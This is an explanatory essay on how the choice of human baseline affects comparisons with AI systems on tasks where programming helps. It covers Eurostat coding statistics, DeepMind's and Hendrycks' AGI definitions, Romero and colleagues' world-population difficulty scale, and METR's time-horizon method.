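# Who AI systems should be compared with when tests need tool skills such as programming

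## Human baselines, tools and the uneven spread of programming skill

A human baseline is the measured performance of a group of people on the same tasks that an AI system attempts. Researchers collect one to judge whether a system is at, above or below human level, because a score of 70% may be poor or remarkable depending on how well people do. The people tested are called baseliners, and the wider group they represent is the reference population. Performance usually means the share of correct answers, but it can also mean time, such as the number of hours a software engineer needs for each problem.

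Anyone who builds a human baseline has to settle which people take part, which tools they may use and which tasks they get.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers tend to use whichever human sample is "easy to get", such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. Other human figures come from specialists. The roughly 70% that Romero and colleagues cite for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, is the average for experts in the relevant field, and a cross-section of adults would surely do much worse. They prefer to use everyone on Earth as the reference population, and define a task's difficulty as the negative logarithm of the share of the world's people who would solve it. With a base of ten, a task that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and a task that one in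 a hundred can solve is at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from existing data such as school assessments. On any scale of this kind, a task can rank as difficult because it takes hard thinking or because few people have learned a skill it requires.

Tool access means which tools, if any, a test-taker may use, such as a calculator, web search or a code interpreter. It can change what a test measures. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If a system can search the internet during the test, the test mostly measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues want the people who provide the human baseline to have the same tools as the AI system.

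How much tools matter depends on the tasks. A code interpreter helps enormously with adding up ten thousand receipts but hardly at all with interpreting a poem. Evaluators therefore partly determine how much tools will matter when they choose the tasks, even if they don't realize it.

### Tool access and tool skill

Tool skill is how well a test-taker can use an available tool. People easily confuse it with tool access, because anyone who has a familiar tool can usually use it. An adult with a calculator, for example, can multiply large numbers.

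Programming is different because an interpreter helps only people who can program. Suppose two people are asked how many whole numbers from one to a million have digits that add up to 27, and each has a Python interpreter, a program that runs instructions written in the Python programming language. One of them can program, and gets the answer, 55,252, by writing a line or two of code that checks every number and counts the matches. The other has never programmed, so having the interpreter doesn't improve their score. The two have equal tool access but very unequal tool skill. Conversely, a programmer whom the rules forbid to use a computer has the skill but no access, and must use combinatorics or give up.

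AI systems usually have the skill to use the tools they are given. The developer or evaluator builds a harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task. If the harness includes an interpreter, a current model already knows how to write code for it. Burnell and colleagues find it awkward that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent on being handed a calculator. The comparison is fair but limited, because most people can use a calculator but can't program, so an interpreter raises the model's score without raising most people's.

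### How many people can program

Most EU residents aged 16 to 74 have not written code. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys computer and internet use every year. Its *Being young in Europe today* (2023) reports that, as of 2021, 6% of residents in that age group had written code in a programming language, as had 13% of those aged 16 to 29.

The article describes these numbers as counting people who had ever written code. However, the underlying measure is labelled as counting only people who had written code in the previous three months, according to DBnomics' *Individuals' level of computer skills (2021 onwards)* (2024), a listing on a site that republishes official statistics. The narrower definition is probably the right one, which means that the 6% leaves out anyone who had learned to program but had not done so recently. The 6% could also include people who had only copied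 out one short exercise, since they could truthfully say yes, but they would gain little from having an interpreter in a timed test.

More recent numbers are higher, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Eurostat's *EU girls excel in digital skills, but trail in coding* (2026) reports that in 2025, 14.9% of internet users aged 16 to 19 had written code in the previous three months (19.8% of boys and 10.0% of girls). The article's text gives no figure for all adults, but it implies an upper limit. Girls of this age were ahead of the general population on every listed activity, by at least 0.4 percentage points, so fewer than 10% of all internet users aged 16 to 74 had written code. The same arithmetic gives about 24% for the advanced features of spreadsheet software, which many test-takers would have on their computers but not know how to use.

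Programming skill also varies widely between groups. In 2021, according to Eurostat, 31% of young men in Austria had written code, compared with 2% in Bulgaria. In 2025, the EU average was 19% for men aged 16 to 29 and 9% for women, according to the Lisbon Council's *Individuals who wrote code in a programming language by sex (2025)*, a think tank's summary of Eurostat data. Both figures are within two percentage points of their 2021 values. In Ireland, the figures were 31% for young men and 5% for young women, while in Albania, which is outside the EU, they were 15% for young men and 24% for young women. If evaluators recruit baseliners without asking about programming, the share who can program will depend heavily on where they recruit and who responds.

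Small samples make this worse. If 6% of adults can program, a random sample of 30 adults will contain about two programmers on average, and roughly one sample in six will contain none. Two evaluators could follow the same recruiting procedure and get noticeably different baselines on any test where code helps.

### Differences among programmers

Limiting the baseliners to people who program does not produce a uniform group either. The classic source on this is a 1968 experiment by Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant, which was designed to test whether programmers worked better online, at a terminal that responded immediately, or offline, handing in their programs and waiting for the results. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic expressions and one to find a way through a maze. The experiment is remembered for how widely the programmers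 differed. On the algebra program, the slowest needed 170 hours of debugging and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of about 28 to 1. Writers on software have repeated that number ever since, often as proof that great programmers are fundamentally different from other programmers.

Lutz Prechelt, a computer scientist then at Karlsruhe, reexamined the data in a 1999 report titled *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading*. The 28:1 ratio pools people who worked online with people who worked offline, so part of the difference comes from the working conditions that the experiment set out to compare. It also rests on only two individuals, the slowest and the fastest, and such a ratio tends to grow with the size of the group even when the underlying spread of ability is the same. Prechelt gathered working times from a much larger set of controlled experiments and divided the median time of the slowest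 quarter of participants by the median time of the fastest quarter, which is a more stable measure. This ratio was typically between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 and rarely exceeded 4 to 1.

A two- or threefold difference in speed between programmers still matters on a test with a time limit. If a strong programmer solves a task in 20 minutes, a weak one may need 50, and would fail under a half-hour limit despite being able to do the task. The gap between people who program and people who do not is much larger, because a non-programmer never finishes a task that really cannot be done without code.

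### Why programming matters more than other specialised skills

Many skills are rarer than programming, such as reading chest X-rays or speaking Finnish. People don't generally worry that this distorts human baselines overall, because each skill helps only with its own subject, and an evaluator can see from the subject of a test whether the skill will be needed.

AI systems write code even for tasks that don't look like programming, such as doing arithmetic, analysing tables of data, counting things and solving puzzles, because a program is more reliable at these jobs than a model working step by step in words. *PAL: Program-aided Language Models*, by Luyu Gao, Aman Madaan and colleagues, which first appeared in 2022, was an early demonstration. It had a model write its solutions to school-level word problems about everyday quantities as short Python programs, and an interpreter did the calculations.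 On a version of the problems with large numbers swapped in, the model got 61% right this way, compared with 23% when it reasoned in ordinary text.

In the puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY, each letter stands for a different digit, no number starts with zero, and the solver has to find the digits that make the sum correct. Someone working with a pencil can start by noticing that two four-digit numbers add up to less than 20,000, so M has to be 1. It follows that O is 0, and the solver then works through the remaining columns, keeping track of what is carried. A model with an interpreter can instead write a program of about a dozen lines that tries all 1,814,400 ways of assigning different digits to the eight letters and prints 9567 + 1085 = 10652 within seconds. A person who programs could do the same, but a person who doesn't would have to solve the puzzle by hand, even if the rules gave everyone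 an interpreter.

Evaluators can sometimes test a model without its interpreter. Burnell and colleagues expect this to become less and less practical, since developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside and the parts may be hard to separate. They also doubt that the results would be informative, because people will use the system with its tools.

Suppose that people who can program solve 90% of the tasks on a test when given an interpreter, and that everyone else solves 40%. An AI system with the same interpreter solves 70%. In a broad sample where 6% can program, the human average is 43%, so the system is far above average and, if scores within each group are close together, ahead of about 94% of people. Compared with programmers alone, it is 20 points behind. Both comparisons use the same test, system and tools, and an evaluator could publish either one as a comparison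 with "humans". Some of the 50-point gap between programmers and everyone else may also be what testing specialists call construct-irrelevant variance, meaning score differences caused by something other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

Evaluators and their critics have proposed five ways to deal with this.

- Sample adults broadly, give them the same tools as the AI system, and accept that many will be unable to use some of them.
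- Limit the baseliners to people who have the tool skills that the tasks call for.
- Choose tasks that need no tool skill, so that the question of who can program does not come up.
- Let people work with whatever tools they normally use, on the grounds that this is how they would do such a task outside a test.
- Split the tasks into skill-specific subtypes, such as those that cannot be done without programming, and compare the system on each subtype with people who have the skill in question.

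## The case for a broad sample of adults given the same tools

The simplest argument for sampling adults broadly is that someone who reads that an AI system has reached human level will probably think it does about as well as people in general, not as well as people who program. Evaluators who measure something narrower should use a narrower term, such as "programmer level".

Broad sampling also keeps the comparison consistent, because the same population takes every test. Claims about general ability combine many tests, and if evaluators compare the system with programmers on one test, radiologists on another and Finnish speakers on a third, the "human" in the combined result is a composite of specialists. Suppose the tests call for ten skills, and one person in ten has each skill. If the skills were unrelated, only one person in ten billion would have all ten, and fewer than ten billion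 people are alive. Real skills tend to go together, so more people than that would have all ten, but anyone who matched the typical specialist in every field would still be extraordinary.

Finally, broad sampling gives evaluators less influence over the result. Whoever decides which baseliners are qualified can greatly change the human average, perhaps without meaning to.

### Google DeepMind's framework

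The cognitive framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 is the most developed version of this view. Its purpose is to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they associate with a system that has all the cognitive capabilities people have. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech and actions
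- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habitual responses

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

The evaluator first gives the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should check them. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format, external tools and any worked examples the system was given. The evaluator then calculates what percentage of the people the system outperformed on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, in which a system might be at the 95th percentile for memory and the 20th for attention.

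Burnell and colleagues would treat a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. They considered the stronger test of requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

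For the baseliners, they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the US. They want a broad sample because they are interested in the full range of human ability. They add the education requirement because they also want to know how systems will perform in real situations, which call for knowledge that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. They don't require programming or any other tool skill, so programmers would be about as common among the baseliners as among adults with that much schooling. They also don't say which country or countries the sample should represent, which could matter a lot for tasks where code helps, since the share of people who program differs so much between countries.

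The education requirement already departs from "people in general", since a large share of the world's adults never finished upper secondary school. Anyone who would prefer to test only programmers could cite this requirement as a precedent, arguing that people also learn programming through training and that some real situations call for it. The best reply is probably that secondary school contributes to all ten faculties, while programming is a specialised skill that most people leave school without. But this is a difference of degree, and the framework gives no rule for where to draw the line.

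The framework is a proposal, and many of the tests it needs did not exist when it came out. Burnell and colleagues launched it alongside a competition, offering $200,000 in prizes, to build tests for the five faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, has a baseline from members of the public, but its tasks need no tool skills.

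### Testing the whole system, tools included

Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with its built-in tools. They point out that separating a model from its tools is difficult in practice, and that the human brain also consists of various interconnected systems and modules. On this view, removing one part of an AI system before testing the rest would be arbitrary.

An interpreter isn't much like a part of the brain, though. People always have their brains during a test, but psychologists usually restrict their tools to control which mental process they are measuring. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this, and their calculator analogy shows that if it is ignored, two companies could put the same model in different harnesses and get different percentiles for "reasoning". That is tolerable if the percentile describes the whole product and the baseliners had the same tools.

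Giving everyone the same tools makes a comparison fair, but the test may no longer measure what it was designed to measure. If the baseliners and the system can both search the web during a test of memory for historical events, the test now compares how well they search. The evaluator has to either ban searching for everyone or stop calling it a memory test. Burnell and colleagues offer no general rule for this, and think evaluators must consider each test separately.

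A code interpreter can also let some test-takers bypass the ability being tested. In a test of working memory, for example, people might have to hold twelve numbers in mind and put them in order. A system with an interpreter can store the list and sort it with one command, and so can a baseliner who programs. Only the baseliners who don't program will still be using working memory, and they will get the lowest scores.

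Tests meant to measure coding are a different case. In the detailed version of their taxonomy, Burnell and colleagues include programming in five of the ten faculties. They list code comprehension under perception, code generation and tool use under generation, coding knowledge under memory, and learning a new coding language under learning. Under problem solving, they list algorithmic problem solving, which they describe as a key part of writing code. Most adults can't write code, so their failure on a task meant to test code generation is not a defect in the baseline. However, the coding entries are a few in a long list, and they don't justify letting coding skill determine the results of a test of attention or working memory.

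### The "well-educated adult"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI systems with "a well-educated adult". A system counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that adult's. The paper bases its tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. The tests cover ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, and each area counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

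They explicitly exclude a superhuman combination of everything educated people collectively know. The same worry about composites of specialists motivates broad sampling.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for specifying its reference group precisely, but the group is less precise than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the tests, and that "well-educated" doesn't mean having a college degree. The tests cover calculus, art history, musical judgment and reaction time, among many other things, so very few people with degrees would get 100%. The well-educated adult is therefore a standard that Hendrycks and colleagues set, not a group that anyone sampled. An evaluator decides whether the system can do each kind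 of task, without necessarily testing any people. Burnell and colleagues cite this work as an example of earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Programming hardly comes up, because none of the ten areas covers it and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how that is valuable mainly for work. They are also much stricter than Google DeepMind about tools. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses external search to make up for unreliable recall, since the search hides a weakness in its own memory. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model that uses an interpreter to make up for weak arithmetic. So although both groups have something like an educated adult in mind, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same system if it relied heavily on tools.

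### A scale based on everyone in the world

Romero and colleagues use an even broader comparison group, the whole world population, including babies and people with cognitive decline. They note that this may make "human level" easier for an AI system to reach than a healthy, educated sample would.

Their difficulty scale is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would succeed at a task under exam conditions, and B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, each additional level means that a tenth as many people succeed.

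The base can be a number other than 10. Romero and colleagues started from the existing ADeLe scales, on which a language model rates how much of each ability a task demands, and looked at how quickly the estimated success rate fell from one level to the next. It fell about fivefold per level for knowledge, about seventeenfold for attention, and by less than half for comprehension. They therefore suggest using a different base for each ability to make levels comparable across scales.

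To estimate p, Romero and colleagues collected text-only questions from five sources with published human results. These included PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds; TIMSS, which tests younger pupils in mathematics and science; and ICAR, a set of free reasoning tests. They gave a language model each question, a description of the people who took the test, and the share of them who answered it correctly. They then asked it what share of the world's population would answer correctly. In one PISA question, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% got it right. The model had to adjust this number for people's ages, access to education and health, and for how much they forget after leaving school. The researchers repeated this with 27 wordings of the prompt and five models.

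### How reliable the estimates are

Nobody knows the true success rate for the whole world, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller version of the problem. They gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people or one country's pupils, and had them estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points and correlated with the true rates at above 0.92. On PISA, they were off by 9 to 11 points. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, with correlations between about 0.5 and 0.7.

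These numbers are less impressive when compared with simply assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. By the averages that Romero and colleagues report, that assumption would have been off by about 7 points on ICAR, so the models roughly halved the error there. On TIMSS, it would have been off by about 13 points, with a correlation of 0.83. Three of the five models had larger errors than that, and all five had lower correlations, so the models mostly did worse than the simple assumption on TIMSS.

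The TIMSS results also depended heavily on the country. The correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 in a cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, where the estimates were almost useless for telling which questions were harder. This is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the whole world, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

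The models also disagreed in their estimates for the world population. On the ICAR questions, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's differed by 34 points. The two models' estimates must have differed from each other by at least about 17 points on average, and no data exist to show which model was closer to the world population's true results.

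Other researchers have found that language models are poor judges of what people find difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT, a US college admission test. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the difficulty for real test-takers. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1, at 0.34 against 0.44, and advanced models tended to overestimate the students. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that the newer GPT 5.4 also tended to underestimate how difficult reading and writing questions were. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study by Brant and colleagues in which all ten models tested tended to underestimate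 the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam.

This evidence doesn't transfer directly, because Romero and colleagues gave their models a real success rate to start from, which makes estimating much easier. The direction of the bias still matters, because if a model overestimates people, p is too high and L too low, and an AI system that solves the task gets too little credit.

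The method is probably weakest for tasks that need code, because none of the five sources is a test of programming and small errors matter far more when few people succeed. If the estimate of p is 3 percentage points too high, L changes only from 0.30 to 0.28 for a task that half the world can do, but drops from 2.4 to 1.5 for a task that 0.4% of the world can do. In such cases, multiplying a survey estimate of how many people program by a measured success rate among programmers would be better than asking a language model.

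### Hard tasks and rare training

As an invented example, suppose that 2% of the world's people can program, that 20% of those programmers can solve a certain task with an interpreter, and that nobody else can solve it. Then p = 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, and with B = 10 the task is at level 2.4. If the reference population were only programmers, p would be 0.20 and the task would be at level 0.7.

The difference of 1.7 levels is −log₁₀(0.02), where 0.02 is the share of people who program. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the task's level for everyone is its level for programmers plus the 1.7 levels that reflect how rare programming is. The table adds an easy coding task and a logic puzzle that programming doesn't help solve.

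| Invented task | Programmers who solve it | Everyone who solves it | Level for everyone | Level for programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder coding task | 20% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Easy coding task | 90% | 1.8% | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| Logic puzzle | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

On the world scale, the harder coding task and the logic puzzle are equally difficult. Most people would say the puzzle is much harder, because nearly everyone who tries it fails, while one in five people with the right training can do the coding task. Even the easy coding task ranks as harder than a level 1.3 puzzle, which one person in twenty could solve.

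The levels of the coding tasks also depend on what schools teach. If the share of people who can program rose from 2% to 10%, and the new programmers were as good as the existing ones, the harder coding task would fall from level 2.4 to 1.7 without any change to the task, while the puzzle would stay at the same level.

Romero and colleagues defend their choice of population by comparing it to the choice of the metre, which people originally defined by the size of the Earth but can use to measure anything. In their view, the world population only fixes the units, and evaluators can then place any group of people on the scale, including programmers. But when tasks need a rare skill, the choice of population also changes which tasks are harder, whereas a change of unit never changes which of two objects is longer. The harder coding task and the puzzle are tied when the reference population is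 everyone, but 1.7 levels apart when it is programmers.

To find out how much of a task's difficulty comes from needing training that few people have, researchers could teach programming to a random sample of adults for a few months and then see how many can solve the task. The more of them who succeed, the more of the difficulty was due to lack of training rather than the task itself. An ordinary human baseline can't separate these two causes, since it measures only what people can do on the day of the test.

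### When people cannot use the tools they are given

The main weakness of the broad-sample view is that adults given a tool may not be able to use it. *Position*, an earlier Google DeepMind paper that defines levels of AGI (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), deals with this by calculating percentiles only among adults who have the relevant skill. For instance, it would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both that paper and the 2026 framework, which has no such restriction.

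Tests can allow for differences in language more easily than for differences in programming skill. If a Finn who speaks no English does badly on an English writing test, the result doesn't measure how well that person writes. In the 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues require mastery of only one language for reading comprehension and count knowledge of further languages as part of memory, so the Finn could take the test in Finnish. This solution rarely works for programming, because a person who doesn't know Python usually doesn't know another programming language either.

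How much this distorts the results depends on how many tasks need code. Suppose a reasoning test has 100 tasks, 20 of which require programming. A typical adult solves 60 of the other 80 and none of the 20, scoring 60. An AI system solves only 50 of the 80 but all of the 20, scoring 70. If the evaluator adds up the scores, which is the most basic method that Burnell and colleagues suggest, the system is rated above the typical adult at reasoning, even though it did worse on the tasks the adult could attempt. If the test had the same 80 tasks but only 5 coding tasks, the adult would win by 60 to 55.

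Defenders of broad sampling can reply that rare skills are part of the distribution of human ability. Adults differ in vocabulary, mental arithmetic and chess partly because they have had different amounts of practice, and evaluators don't normally correct for that. AI systems also acquired their programming skill through training. If an AI system solves a problem that most adults can't solve even with a code interpreter, that is a real difference in ability, and anyone trying to predict AI's effects on work or its potential for misuse would want to know about it.

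A broad sample still includes programmers. Suppose 60 people in a sample of 1,000 adults can program, and all of them outscore every non-programmer on a test. A system at the median has outscored only non-programmers, but one at the 99th percentile has outscored 990 people, including at least 50 of the programmers. Readers can therefore learn something about how a system compares with programmers from the top of the distribution, as long as the sample is large. A sample of 100 would include only about six programmers, which is too few to say much.

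This is a good reply if the claim is that a system solves more of these tasks than 94% of adults with the same tools. It doesn't support the claim that the system reasons better than 94% of adults, because some of those adults may have failed only because they lacked programming skill. The stronger claim is tempting with Google DeepMind's profiles because they label each percentile with a faculty such as "reasoning" or "memory". Evaluators who use those labels with a broad sample need to make sure that code gives little or no advantage on the tasks, unless they mean to test coding.

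## The case for comparing only with people who can use the tools

Morris and colleagues calculate percentiles only among adults who have the relevant skill, and there is a strong argument for doing the same when tasks require programming. A person who can't program will fail both a five-minute bug fix and an eight-hour engineering project, so their results don't show which is harder. Testing specialists call this a floor effect. On a logarithmic scale of difficulty, including non-programmers only raises every coding task by the same amount, so the measured differences between those tasks depend entirely on the programmers' results.

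People who can't program are also the wrong comparison if the question is whose work an AI system could do. A company considering an AI system for a programming job would otherwise give the job to a software engineer. Knowing that the system outperforms 94% of adults is of little use to the company if it would never have hired any of them.

Comparing only with people who can use the tools is also much cheaper. If 6% of adults can program, an evaluator who recruits at random needs about 17 people to get one programmer, and has to pay the other 16 to look at tasks they can't begin. Some evaluators therefore screen for the skill directly. ABC-Bench, a biology benchmark, required Python.

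### METR's time horizon

The most influential comparison of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it, not the time the AI system takes. The measure depends on timing only people with the skills to do the tasks, because someone who never finishes a task has no completion time.

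*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour machine learning projects from another METR benchmark, RE-Bench, and 66 were new tasks that take 30 seconds or less. One of the shortest, identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script, takes about three seconds. Writing a Python script to convert data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours.

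For the longer tasks, METR hired skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. METR's own employees did the very short tasks in a web app that could time them more accurately.

The contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, generally had the same instructions and tools. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could catch cheating. It paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. On the HCAST tasks, it banned AI tools and discarded attempts that used them, because those times would partly have measured another AI system.

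People made about 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks. They succeeded in 286 attempts at the longer ones, but Kwa and colleagues give the total number of those attempts as 558 in the main text, which counts HCAST and RE-Bench together, and as roughly 460 in an appendix on HCAST. The success rate on the longer tasks was therefore between 51% and 62%, which is low for professionals attempting tasks in their own fields.

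### From human times to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues calculate the length of an HCAST task as the geometric mean of its successful completion times. They multiply the n completion times together and take the nth root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean gives less weight to very slow attempts, and they found that it predicted the AI systems' performance better. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

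Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times. If a task has a graded score, the evaluators convert it to a pass or a fail using a threshold that represents human performance. Finally, they fit an S-shaped curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The fitting procedure sets h and β separately for each system so that the predicted success rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

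Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The formula then simplifies to p = h / (h + t), and the system should succeed on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks.

The formula contains only the difference between log h and log t, so the horizon is proportional to the human times. If METR had hired people who took twice as long on every task, every system's horizon would have doubled. The growth rate would have stayed the same, because doubling all the horizons leaves the ratios between them unchanged. This is why METR's staff put much more trust in the trend than in any single horizon. In the original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

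### A second restriction: dropping failed attempts

METR restricted the baseliners when it hired them, and again when it analysed the results, by not counting failed attempts towards a task's length. If a cybersecurity specialist gave up on a task after three hours and somebody else finished it, the specialist's attempt does not affect METR's estimate of the task's length.

Kwa and colleagues did this partly because measuring how people's chance of success rises with time would have taken far more attempts at each task than they could afford. They also wanted to exclude failures whose causes don't apply to AI systems. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme made such failures more likely, since a struggling contractor could often expect to earn more by guessing or giving up and moving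 on to another task.

Leaving out people who lacked the expertise follows the same logic as not hiring non-programmers. Someone who has never written code for a graphics processor might need weeks to learn, and counting those weeks would make the task's length a measure of training time. But the filter also removes people who had the right expertise and found the task hard. The remaining times come from the people who did best, some of whom may have been lucky in their first approach.

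Suppose five people attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 and 3 hours, and the other three give up after 4 hours. METR's method gives a length of about 2.4 hours. If the other three would have succeeded eventually, each would have needed more than 4 hours, so the geometric mean for all five would be at least 3.3 hours. The task would count as at least a third longer, and a system that solved it would get more credit.

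Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the filter makes tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what AI systems can do. They expect the effect to be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

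The baseliners' own time horizon also gives an idea of how much their failures matter. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to people as to AI systems, they got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, though one might expect about eight because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. They consider the figure artificially low because so many people gave up for financial reasons. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead counts the human failures as they stand and compares AI systems with the baseliners' actual success rates. On that measure, AI horizons have risen much more steeply. METR's approach compares a system with the people who managed the task, while the alternative compares it with everyone hired to try.

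Nine months after the paper, one of its main authors estimated in a METR note that different conventions for measuring human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Switching from the geometric mean to the ordinary average would alone lengthen the task times by about 25%. Counting a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X would lengthen them further, while hiring top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would shorten them. The author considers METR's choices reasonable, but accepts that they were judgement calls and that consistency mattered most.

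### People with the skill but not the context

Requiring programming skill doesn't make the baseliners equivalent to the people who normally do the work. Kwa and colleagues tested this with issues that METR staff had needed to fix in one of METR's code repositories as part of their jobs. They compared how long the repository's maintainers and outside contractors took. Maintainers then graded the solutions. A score of 1 meant that the code was ready to use, 0.75 that it had small flaws but was acceptable, and 0.25 that it needed changes first.

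| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 1 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part issue (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long. However, the low end comes from the contractor whose solution wasn't good enough to use, and finishing it properly would have taken longer. The three acceptable solutions took about 14 to 19 times as long.

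These ratios probably don't apply to longer work. In all four cases, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning an unfamiliar repository than a general difference in speed. If so, a contractor might need nine or ten hours for a job that takes a maintainer eight, not several days. Four issues are too few to be sure, and large projects may require much more background knowledge than small fixes.

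The contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques that the repository used. One question was "what is bootstrapping again?", referring to a standard statistical method. The AI systems knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. They failed in all of about 30 attempts to add the comments to the ten files, although this was the simplest issue for the maintainers. The systems' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

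A similar gap appeared in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in public software projects. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks that the annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes.

For this reason, METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. METR's tasks are self-contained, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts, they found that human baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port.

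METR's contractors know less about the code than ordinary employees do, which makes tasks look longer, but they are probably better engineers than average, which has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured both effects on the same tasks, so it isn't clear which is larger.

### RE-Bench and SciPredict

METR had already compared AI systems with selected experts in RE-Bench, which it published in 2024. In that study, 61 machine learning experts made 71 attempts at seven research engineering problems, such as making a training script run faster. METR gave them eight hours and recorded their best score, rather than timing how long they took to reach a target. People who fell short could therefore stay in the comparison with a low score.

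The best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The winner therefore depended on the time allowed, even though the people and problems were the same.

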